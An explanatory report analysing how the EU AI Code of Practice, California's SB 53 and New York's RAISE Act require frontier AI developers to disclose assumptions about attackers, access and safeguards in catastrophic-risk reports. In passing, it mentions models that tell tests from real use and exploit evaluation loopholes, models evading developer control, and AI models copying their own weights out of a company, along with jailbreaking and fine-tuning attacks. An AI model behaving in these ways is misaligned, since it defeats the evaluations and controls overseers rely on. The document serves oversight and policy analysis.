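# Do AI laws require developers to state the assumptions behind their catastrophic-risk reports?

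## What assumptions lie behind a catastrophic-risk claim, and which laws could require them to be stated?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now publish or file reports on whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Since July 2025, the European Union, California and New York have all introduced rules for these reports. Any claim about catastrophic risk rests on assumptions about who would misuse the model, how they would get access to it, and whether its protections would still be in place. A few clauses in each set of rules determine whether a company has to state those assumptions.

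The models in question are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check for itself, and California and New York use the amount of computation in training. In both states, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, so California's law directs a state department to review the definition every year.

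The two states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, describes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

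- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU instead uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as risks from the most advanced models.

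In a catastrophic-risk assessment, a developer examines whether a particular model poses a catastrophic risk. The developer first publishes a framework describing its method, including the level of ability at which it would become concerned. It then tests the model, considers how well the model's protections would hold, and decides whether to release it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. California and New York both require a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and both accept a system card as that report.

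Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That finding assumes the attacker is a novice, and assuming a different attacker would make it a different finding.

### The three assumptions

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "Model M does not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon." Risk assessments exist to support or refute conclusions like this, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence what the developer found.

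When the developer wrote "anyone", it may have had in mind a novice working alone, with no laboratory training, little money and a few months. Perhaps its testers gave the model to a group of novices, who did no better than another group that had only a search engine. That would be decent evidence about novices but very weak evidence about a trained team with funding, which doesn't need introductory explanations and would benefit, if at all, from help with the hard problems on which it is stuck. Equally, a trial with specialists would be weak evidence about novices, because specialists might learn nothing from Model M while a beginner learned a great deal that specialists already know. A claim about "anyone" therefore needs evidence about both. The *assumed attacker* is the person or group that a risk claim supposes will misuse or steal the model, with their skill, money and time.

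The next assumption concerns the *access conditions*, meaning how the attacker reaches the model. In a chat product, the developer can monitor conversations, cap usage and close accounts. A programming interface, through which customers connect their own software to the model, allows an attacker to add tools and automate thousands of attempts, though the requests still pass through the developer's computers. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model in private, train it further and use as much computing power as they can pay for. Some developers publish their weights for download, and a thief might copy unpublished ones. According to the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the software around a model and the computing resources available when it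 runs can alter how well its protections work. A test of Model M in a monitored chat window is therefore weak evidence about a stolen copy.

The meaning of the sentence about Model M also depends on whether the testers left the model's protections on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. If the testers left these protections on, the sentence describes the model and its protections together. Model M might then have plenty of dangerous knowledge and still pass, and the claim would become false once someone found a way around the filters. If the testers removed the protections first and Model M was still of little use, the claim describes the model's own abilities and would still hold if the filters failed. Tests can also fall in between, such as when testers may try to trick the model out of its refusals.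 Below, *safeguard status* means whether a test or claim concerns the model with its protections on, weakened or removed.

The assumptions constrain one another. An attacker with downloaded weights can leave out any filter that runs on the developer's servers and can try to train the refusals away, so a claim about downloaded weights with safeguards on is close to meaningless. A skilled team is also more likely than a novice to get past whatever protections remain. Written out in full, Model M's sentence might mean this:

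> With its filters on and its accounts monitored, Model M does not significantly help an untrained person working alone to make a biological weapon.

Or it might mean this:

> With its safeguards removed and its weights in the attacker's hands, Model M does not significantly help a trained and funded team make a biological weapon.

The second claim is much harder to establish. A developer with good evidence for only the first could publish the short form in good faith, and many readers would probably interpret it as something closer to the second.

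Even if a developer stated all three assumptions, "significantly" would still need a point of comparison. The state definitions supply part of one by excluding risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside foundation models. The result also depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

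### The three instruments

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that supports a binding regulation, the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their obligations under the Act, although, according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The obligations the Code covers have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code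 of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, and models released before the obligations began must comply by 2 August 2027.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a mandatory state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). It covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Its heavier duties, including those about catastrophic-risk assessments, apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates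 had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York also has a state statute, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives both dates. The New York State Senate's published text uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and already has a registration portal. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers,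 including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027.

The two state laws matter outside their own states partly because Congress has not replaced them. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* listed the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

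### Kinds of duty

A legal text can cover an assumption in more than one way, and the differences matter when a developer leaves the assumption out. A duty to state an assumption is *express* when the text names that assumption. If a law told developers to "state the skill and resources of the attacker considered", Model M's developer would have to say whether it had considered a novice or a trained team, and an official could check the report against that wording.

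A law creates an *indirect* duty when it requires something else that a developer can hardly supply without stating the assumption. For example, a rule might require developers to report how many attempts their testers needed to get past the model's filters. The rule would not mention safeguard status, but any honest answer would reveal that the filters were on. Indirect duties are a matter of degree, and careful readers may disagree about whether a vague answer would comply.

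A *self-imposed* duty comes from a developer's own framework. California and New York each require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a developer that promises in its framework to test models with safeguards removed and report the results can break the law by failing to do so. The strength of the duty depends on each company's wording. It can also weaken over time, because a developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

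Where none of these applies, a developer has no duty to state the assumption, though some may do so as good practice.

The rules also differ in who receives the statement. Under the EU Code, a developer sends its main risk document, the Safety and Security Model Report, to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. A developer could describe its assumed attacker there in detail, and the public might never see the description. In California and New York, developers publish transparency reports on their own websites, though they may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

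A confidential filing can include facts that would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how testers defeated a filter. But outside scientists can challenge an assumption, such as that novices are the attackers to worry about, only if the developer makes it public.

California and, from 2027, New York also receive confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their frontier models internally. Developers normally send these summaries every three months to California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's new office, and both states exempt them from public-records requests.

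## What must a Model Report under the EU Code say about attackers, access and safeguards?

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code agrees to give the European AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk that it places on the market. Signatories must compare the risk when their safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's full abilities are brought out, and they must explain what they assumed about how people would use the model. The chapter does not expressly require them to state the skill or resources of the person they expect to misuse the model.

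The table shows a grade for each duty. It divides the assumed attackers into two groups because the chapter treats people who misuse a model differently from people who steal one.

| Assumption | Main clauses | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard status | Measures 7.3(1)(d)(ii), 7.1(3) and 7.3(2) | Express for the overall risk, indirect for individual tests |
| Access conditions | Measures 7.3(1)(b), 7.3(1)(e)(iv) and 7.3(1)(g) | Express for use and integration in general, indirect for an attacker's tools and computing budget |
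| Assumed attacker (misuse) | Measures 7.3(1)(c) and 7.2(2), Appendix 3.2 | Indirect |
| Assumed attacker (theft) | Measures 6.1 and 7.3(3) | Express |

### How to read the list of contents

Commitment 7 of the chapter's ten commitments covers the Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes the model, and under Measure 7.2, it justifies its decision to go ahead. Measure 7.3, by far the longest, covers the risk assessment. Under Measure 7.4, the signatory adds any reports by outside evaluators, and under Measure 7.5, it adds any developments that alter the wider risk, such as a new training technique.

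Most of what a report reveals about the three assumptions comes from Measure 7.3. Its first point requires the results of the risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them including" eight items. The chapter's glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, so a signatory can't treat the eight items as complete. An assumption not on the list could still be information a reader needs to understand the results.

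It's uncertain how far an official could press that argument. In the chapter's recitals, which are introductory statements of principle, signatories agree that readers should interpret the text in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that the level of detail in reports should be proportionate to the risk. An official could cite that aim when asking for the attacker's assumed budget, but a developer could cite proportionality to defend leaving it out.

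The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives an example of how to interpret the chapter, using Commitment 8, on who inside a company manages risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means that an interpretation should leave a provision with some practical effect. The same method suits Commitment 7 and gives a different answer for each assumption.

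### Safeguard status

The chapter calls safeguards "mitigations." Safety mitigations, such as filters and training the model to refuse, limit what a user can get from the model. Security mitigations, such as encryption and controls on staff access, make the model harder to steal.

Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) addresses safeguard status most directly. It requires a signatory to compare the systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented" and "with the model fully elicited". Model M's developer would therefore need two estimates of the risk from biological weapons, one for the model with its filters and monitoring in place, and one for the model after testers have drawn out its full capabilities. A report with only one of these estimates would be visibly incomplete.

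In context, "fully elicited" means nearly the same as "with safeguards removed". The glossary defines elicitation as work that allows an accurate measurement of the full range of a model's capabilities, and testers can't measure that range while the model refuses to answer. Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams must have adequate access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. They must also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. A developer that tested Model M only through its public chat window could hardly call the model fully elicited. Appendix 3.4 doesn't require the developer to make a helpful-only version, but without one it would still have to get past the refusals some other way.

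The comparison can be crude, however, because Measure 3.4 allows a signatory to express a risk estimate in words, such as a score of "moderate" or "critical". A developer could formally satisfy the clause by writing that the risk is moderate with mitigations and critical without them. The AI Office would then know that the case for release depends on the safeguards, which is much more than it would learn from "Model M does not significantly help anyone". It still would not know how much the safeguards reduce the risk or how sure the developer is.

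The duty is less direct for individual tests. Signatories must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, describe how they ran the evaluations, and show how scores compare across versions of the model and across test settings. The glossary counts versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations" as versions of the same model. So if Model M scored 30% on a test of laboratory knowledge with its refusals in place and 80% without them, both scores belong in the report, along with an explanation of what differed. If the developer tested only one version, its description of the test would normally show which one, but no clause requires it to label each score with the version tested.

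Under Measure 7.1(3), the signatory must also describe the versions that it places on the market or uses, including how their mitigations and risks differ. This matters when a developer offers a less restricted version to vetted customers, an arrangement known as trusted access. A cybersecurity company might, for example, get a version that answers questions about attacks that the public version refuses. A claim about Model M with its filters on would then be untrue of the version those customers have. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an expert paper published in October 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says that evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public release and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access. If so, developers' tests have not fully covered the versions they have to describe.

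The same measure seems to cover versions used only inside the company. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, so the description should include a version without refusals that staff use every day.

Measure 7.3(2) requires a signatory to describe all its safety mitigations, explain how they meet the standard in Measure 5.1, and state their limitations. Under Measure 5.1, mitigations must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its refusals) and fine-tuning attacks. So the developer must argue that its protections would withstand an attack, given how it distributes the model. For Model M, an obvious limitation would be that the filters don't apply to a copy running elsewhere.

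Under Appendix 3.3, the more the case for release relies on those protections, the more broadly and deeply the developer must test them. If Model M's developer argues that the model is harmless even without its filters, it needs to test the filters only lightly. It must test them heavily if it argues that the model is dangerous but the filters work, because the case for release then depends entirely on them. In either case, it must consider how well the mitigations work, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The results count as model evaluations and go into the report.

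Appendix 3.3 requires state-of-the-art techniques, which should exclude the weakest tests, but it doesn't specify how much effort testing must involve. Two developers could both report that their filters survived adversarial testing when one had given a couple of employees a week and the other had paid outside specialists for three months. One of GovAI's five priorities for improvement is reporting how well safeguards perform and withstand biological misuse.

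Developers must also supply a model specification, which describes how they intend the model to behave. Under Measure 7.1(4), it must include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins) and the topics on which the model should refuse requests. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this formalises a practice OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted. The specification helps readers check what a developer intended its safeguards to cover, but tests are needed to show whether the model actually refuses.

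### Access conditions

The word "assumptions" appears once in Measure 7.3, in point (1)(b), which requires signatories to explain their "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems.

In its ordinary sense, this covers the kinds of product in which the model will appear. A developer might assume that most people will use Model M through a chat window, that some businesses will connect it to their databases, and that a few will let it operate a web browser by itself. It is less clear whether the developer must also state how it expects an attacker to use the model. The phrase about building the model into AI systems suggests that the requirement concerns commercial customers, but the glossary's definition of "use" covers use by any actor and makes no exception for criminals. The chapter's recitals also commit signatories to consider surrounding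 software and available computing power, so far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The broader interpretation is better. If Model M's developer assumes that attackers will reach the model only through a monitored chat window, that is an assumption about how people will use the model, and probably the most important one in the report. But a developer that took the narrower view could describe only its customers, and it would not be obvious to an official that the report had left out attackers.

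The description of elicitation supplies part of that missing information. Under Measure 7.3(1)(e)(iv), the developer must describe how testers elicited the model in line with Appendix 3.2, which mentions adjusting the computing power available for each answer, the usage limits, the tools and the "scaffolding" (software that organises a model's work by, for instance, giving it a memory or letting it retry). Each of these is also an access condition. If testers let Model M make 100 attempts at every problem with a code interpreter and a library of scientific papers, a reader can tell from the description alone that the results cover attackers with that much access or less.

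Appendix 3.2 also requires the tests to at least match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, including any integrations it plans or is considering. They must also match any integrations the developer knows people already use with similar models, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, a developer that intends to connect Model M to protein-design software can't test the model alone and report the result as if it covered the product.

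Measure 7.3(1)(g) requires the signatory to describe the access and other resources it gave its internal testing teams and independent external evaluators. Under Appendix 3.4, adequate resources include enough computing power, staff and time, as well as access, where appropriate, to the model's internal signals and its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering). The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

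This helps the AI Office judge how hard the testers tried, but it's weak evidence about the attacker the developer had in mind. A testing team with 20 business days and access to the model's internals can do far more than someone with an ordinary chat account, but perhaps less than a thief who can experiment with a stolen copy for a year. The Model Report may also omit the description, because a signatory can arrange for external evaluators to send their part directly to the AI Office at the same time.

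Developers can check some of their assumptions about use once a model is on sale. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to analyse how people use a model after release and feed the findings into risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). For example, Model M's developer might assume that people will mostly type questions by hand, then find in its logs that automated programs are sending thousands of requests an hour. Those logs would not show how people use downloaded or stolen weights.

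### The assumed attacker

A developer goes through several steps between imagining an attacker and writing the report, and the attacker can be left out at any of them.

Under Measure 2.2 of the Code, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise. For biological weapons, a developer might write several pages about a graduate student with access to a university laboratory, or only that a malicious actor uses the model to obtain a pathogen.

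Under Measure 3.3, the developer then builds on the scenarios with risk modelling (often called "threat modelling"), a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a harm could come about. The methods must be at least state of the art, and a model of deliberate misuse that left out the attacker would have trouble meeting that standard. However, Measure 7.3(1)(c) requires only a description of the results. A result such as "Our modelling found that production of the agent is the main bottleneck" might be true of a beginner and false of a trained microbiologist.

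The chapter comes closest to naming the misuser's skill and resources in Appendix 1.3.3, which lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among possible sources of risk. The list is meant to help signatories identify which risks their model poses, but every signatory must already treat the four risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 7.3(1)(a), which requires a description of the identification process, covers only the open-ended search for other risks. So for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the attacker's capacity matters most, a signatory has no clear duty to report that it considered it. If it did gather such information, Measure 3.3 requires it to use the information in its modelling.

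The definitions of the specified risks give a little more guidance on attackers. The weapons and cyberattack definitions both include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. For weapons, lower barriers matter most to novices, and greater impact matters most to people who could already make a weapon. A developer that tested Model M only with novices would therefore have an incomplete assessment, even if it never named a type of attacker.

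Appendix 3.2 contains the strongest indirect duty to state assumptions about attackers. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the developer's scenario, so the developer has to decide who those actors are and how skilled they are at elicitation. Since the report must describe how testers elicited the model in line with the appendix, it ought to reveal what the developer decided.

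A developer can still avoid naming any attacker. The appendix also requires state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, and testers who achieve that will probably outperform most novices and many trained scientists. A developer could therefore write that its testers were better at elicitation than any relevant misuse actor, and this may well be true. But an attack depends on more than elicitation. Someone who is excellent at prompting a model may be unable to grow a cell culture, and a complete account of the testers' methods would still leave out whether the imagined attacker had a laboratory, assistants or money.

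The choice of test also affects what a Model Report reveals about the assumed attacker. Measure 3.2 mentions human uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, as one of several possible methods. A developer that ran such a study would have to describe it, presumably including who took part. If the participants were first-year students, readers would know what kind of attacker the evidence was about. A developer that relied on question sets would have no participants to describe.

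Suppose Model M's developer put all this together and wrote:

> Model M poses a low risk of enabling a biological attack with our mitigations in place, and a moderate risk when fully elicited. Our testers used a version without refusals, with laboratory-design tools and ample computing time, and their elicitation matched or exceeded that of relevant misuse actors.

An official reading this would know the safeguard status and a fair amount about access, but not whether "moderate" referred to one person in a garage or a funded group with its own laboratory.

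It is unclear whether the passage breaches the Code. The opening words of Measure 7.3(1) support finding a breach, because a reader can't understand "moderate" without knowing whom it concerns. The AI Office also can't check whether testers matched the relevant misuse actors if it doesn't know who those actors were, so accepting the passage would leave that part of Appendix 3.2 with little practical effect. In the developer's defence, no item on the list mentions the misuser. The drafters also described attackers precisely when they dealt with theft, which suggests that they could have done so here and chose not to. The proportionality recital also allows less detail where the risk is smaller.

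The first case seems stronger for the type of attacker, since "relevant misuse actors" has no content until the developer says who they are, even if only "people with no laboratory training". That case is much weaker for exact numbers, such as a budget or a period of months, because a reader can follow the reasoning without them and nothing in Measure 7.3 or Appendix 3.2 calls for them. The Code therefore probably requires a rough description of the attacker and leaves the rest to the developer. GovAI's report takes a similar view of the Code in general, finding that signatories have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. It adds that the AI Office has difficulty comparing developers' evaluations because their methods, baselines and formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift, and acknowledges that some of its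 proposals would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

A developer can also commit itself to describing an attacker through the risk tiers in its own framework. Signatories must define these tiers, and Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable and expressed in terms of the model's capabilities. One company might define a tier as the ability to answer difficult virology questions, while another defines it as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a known pathogen. Both definitions appear to comply. Measure 1.2 commits each company to carry out what its framework describes, and the justification in the Model Report has to apply the tiers, so the second company's report would have to consider an attacker with basic scientific training.

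### Attackers who steal the model

Theft is the only case in which signatories must explicitly name attackers. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the threat actors that its security mitigations should protect against. These must include "non-state external threats", insiders, and any other threat actors it expects. Measure 7.3(3) requires the Model Report to describe the Security Goal, the mitigations, and how they meet the goal.

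The glossary describes non-state external threats as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target company. The glossary gives no numbers for insider threats, which it defines broadly enough to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy their own weights out of the company.

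The minimum list doesn't mention governments, but a signatory that expects a state to try to steal its model has to include that state among the other expected threat actors. The signatory makes this judgement itself, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer of one of the world's most advanced models would find it hard to argue that no state was interested in stealing it.

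These details describe the thief, who may not be the person who uses the model. Ten hackers could copy Model M's weights and sell them to a group that wants a biological weapon, and the Security Goal would cover only the hackers. The goal still affects how far to trust a claim about misuse. If the developer designed its security to stop ten professionals with EUR 1 million, it has no strong grounds for assuming that a better-funded state can't get the weights. Any claim that depends on filters running on the developer's servers would then have to exclude that state and anyone it gave a copy to.

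The glossary's definition could also serve as a model for an express duty about misusers. The drafters could, for example, have defined a standard attacker with an undergraduate degree in biology, a year to spare and EUR 50,000, and required signatories to estimate the risk from that person. They may have defined a standard attacker only for theft because they could draw on established security guidance. Measure 7.3(3) mentions a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. Defining a standard biological attacker might also be more contentious, because experts could disagree about which skills matter most.

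Commitment 6, which contains the Security Goal, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The commitment also stops applying once the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them. In those cases the developer has no Security Goal to describe, and the report need not expressly name any attacker. When the weights are published, people can misuse the model without stealing it, so the developer's unstated assumptions about misusers matter even more.

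### Conditions that would defeat the justification

Under Measure 7.2(1), the developer must give a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including details of its safety margins. A safety margin must allow for uncertainties such as testers failing to bring out the model's full abilities, or attackers getting around the mitigations. Measure 7.2(2) requires the developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

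That requirement can reveal assumptions that the developer hasn't labelled as such. Suppose the developer considers Model M acceptable because its filters stop novices. The justification would fail if someone published a reliable way past the filters, if the weights leaked, or if a trained team began using the model. Each of these would break an assumption about safeguards, access or attackers, respectively. A developer should be able to describe what would happen if an assumption it relies on were wrong, and Measure 7.2(2) requires it to do so where that is reasonably foreseeable.

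The duty to list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail may do more than the risk scenarios to make a developer disclose its assumptions about the misuser, since a trained team's interest in Model M is plainly foreseeable. But the developer chooses how to describe the conditions, and might write only that the justification would fail if its monitoring found the mitigations had become less effective. A developer that sincerely believed its justification covered every kind of attacker would have no condition about attackers to list.

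The conditions also help decide when the developer has to revise the report. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples include:

- one of the listed conditions coming true;
- a material change in the model's abilities, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs;
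- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new developments, such as better methods of testing, that suggest the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The Code covers changes to access well but doesn't mention new kinds of attacker, although an incident could reveal one. If police found that a trained group had used Model M to solve a problem in producing a toxin, the developer would have to reconsider a justification based on novices, even if it had never listed trained groups as a condition. Vague conditions would be more of a problem before any incident, when nobody could easily tell whether they had been met.

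The developer must complete an update within a reasonable time. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, a more capable model is due on the market in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model. Each updated report includes a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office could see that a developer had gone from assuming novice attackers in January to trained teams in July, provided the January report named the novices.

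### When a report can contain less

The "similarly safe or safer" category lets developers avoid repeating work on models that add little risk. The developer picks a safe reference model, which it must know well and have no reason to consider unacceptably risky. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, if its scores on quick benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and if no known difference, including in safety mitigations, would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

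A qualifying model still needs a Model Report that justifies placing it in this category, but the developer does not need independent external evaluators for the risk concerned. The developer can also reuse earlier parts of an assessment that remain appropriate and refer to information it has already given the AI Office. The assumptions about Model M's smaller successor might therefore appear only in Model M's report, and if they are vague there, they would be vague for the successor too.

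When a developer justifies a new model by comparing it with an older reference model, the assumptions behind the judgement that the older model was safe might not appear in any report. A model placed on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if the AI Office has never received a Model Report on it. The developer may then be comparing the new model's risk scenarios with scenarios it never reported. Measure 7.3 still applies to the new model, which limits the problem, but the report's central claim would be that the new model is no worse than the older one. For these comparisons, the glossary also defines "model" more narrowly, as a single version, whereas in risk assessment generally the term also covers versions with few or no safeguards.

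Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies may reduce the level of detail in their reports to the extent that their size and capacity require, but the wording doesn't allow them to omit an item. Their reports should therefore still include the comparison with and without safeguards, but they could easily leave out a description of the attacker, because that depends on the level of detail.

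The provision may matter little at present, because the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They explain this in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. However, the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the chairs and vice-chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission changes how it applies the threshold, more of the companies developing them are likely to be small.

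Signatories should normally send the AI Office the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, but Measure 7.7 lets any signatory send it up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, which needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Everything in Measure 7.3 can wait for the full report, including the comparison with and without safeguards, the assumptions about use, the results of the risk modelling, the description of elicitation and the Security Goal.

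People could therefore be using Model M for three weeks before the AI Office learned what its developer had assumed about them. The interim report must still justify the release and state the conditions under which that justification would fail, so a developer that drafted those conditions carefully would already have disclosed many of its assumptions. If the developer listed only "a material reduction in the effectiveness of our mitigations", the Office would have to wait for the full report to learn which attackers the mitigations were meant to stop.

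## Who is bound by the EU rules, who sees the report, and what happens if it is incomplete?

The AI Act binds companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not they have signed the Code. A company that hasn't signed must still document how it evaluated its model, but it has more freedom over what to write. The AI Office receives these documents only if it asks for them. The public sees a summary at most. If a report leaves out an assumption, the Commission's best remedy is probably to ask the company about it, because it can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

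### What the Act requires without the Code

Article 53 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request". The documentation covers the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" and must contain at least the items in Annex XI to the Act. For models with systemic risk, these include "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", along with the criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations. Providers of these models must also describe their adversarial testing (deliberate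 attempts to make the model misbehave or to get past its protections) and any adaptations, such as fine-tuning.

Annex XI requires developers to describe adversarial testing only "where applicable". Developers of models with systemic risk can't use that phrase to leave the testing out, because Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Article 55 also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattacks.

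If Model M's developer hadn't signed the Code, a detailed description of its adversarial testing would normally show whether the model's refusals and filters were on, but the developer wouldn't have to estimate the risk both with and without them. Under the general part of Annex XI, it would have to state how it distributes the model, so the AI Office would know whether anyone could download the weights. The annex doesn't cover the skill, money or time of a person who might misuse the model. Article 55 requires the developer to assess the sources of systemic risk, which arguably include such people, but it could comply with a very general answer.

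| | Signatory of the safety chapter | Company that hasn't signed |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI Office gets the documents | Normally by the day of release | When it asks |
| Safeguard status | Express for the overall risk | Indirect, through the description of adversarial testing |
| Access conditions | Express for use and integration in general | Express only for the method of distribution |
| Assumed attacker | Indirect for misuse, express for theft | Weak indirect duty at most |

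A company that hasn't signed the Code still can't ignore it. Article 55 requires such a company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to comply, so officials will presumably compare the alternatives with it. A company that gave only one estimate of Model M's risk might have to explain why the second was unnecessary.

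The Code states that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a Model Report could include every item in Measure 7.3 and still describe an assessment too poor to satisfy Article 55. By the same reasoning, a signatory that leaves something out of its Model Report hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the omission amounted to a breach of the Act, for example because the developer had never properly assessed the risk from trained attackers.

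### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made the same promises about Model Reports as the others but must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

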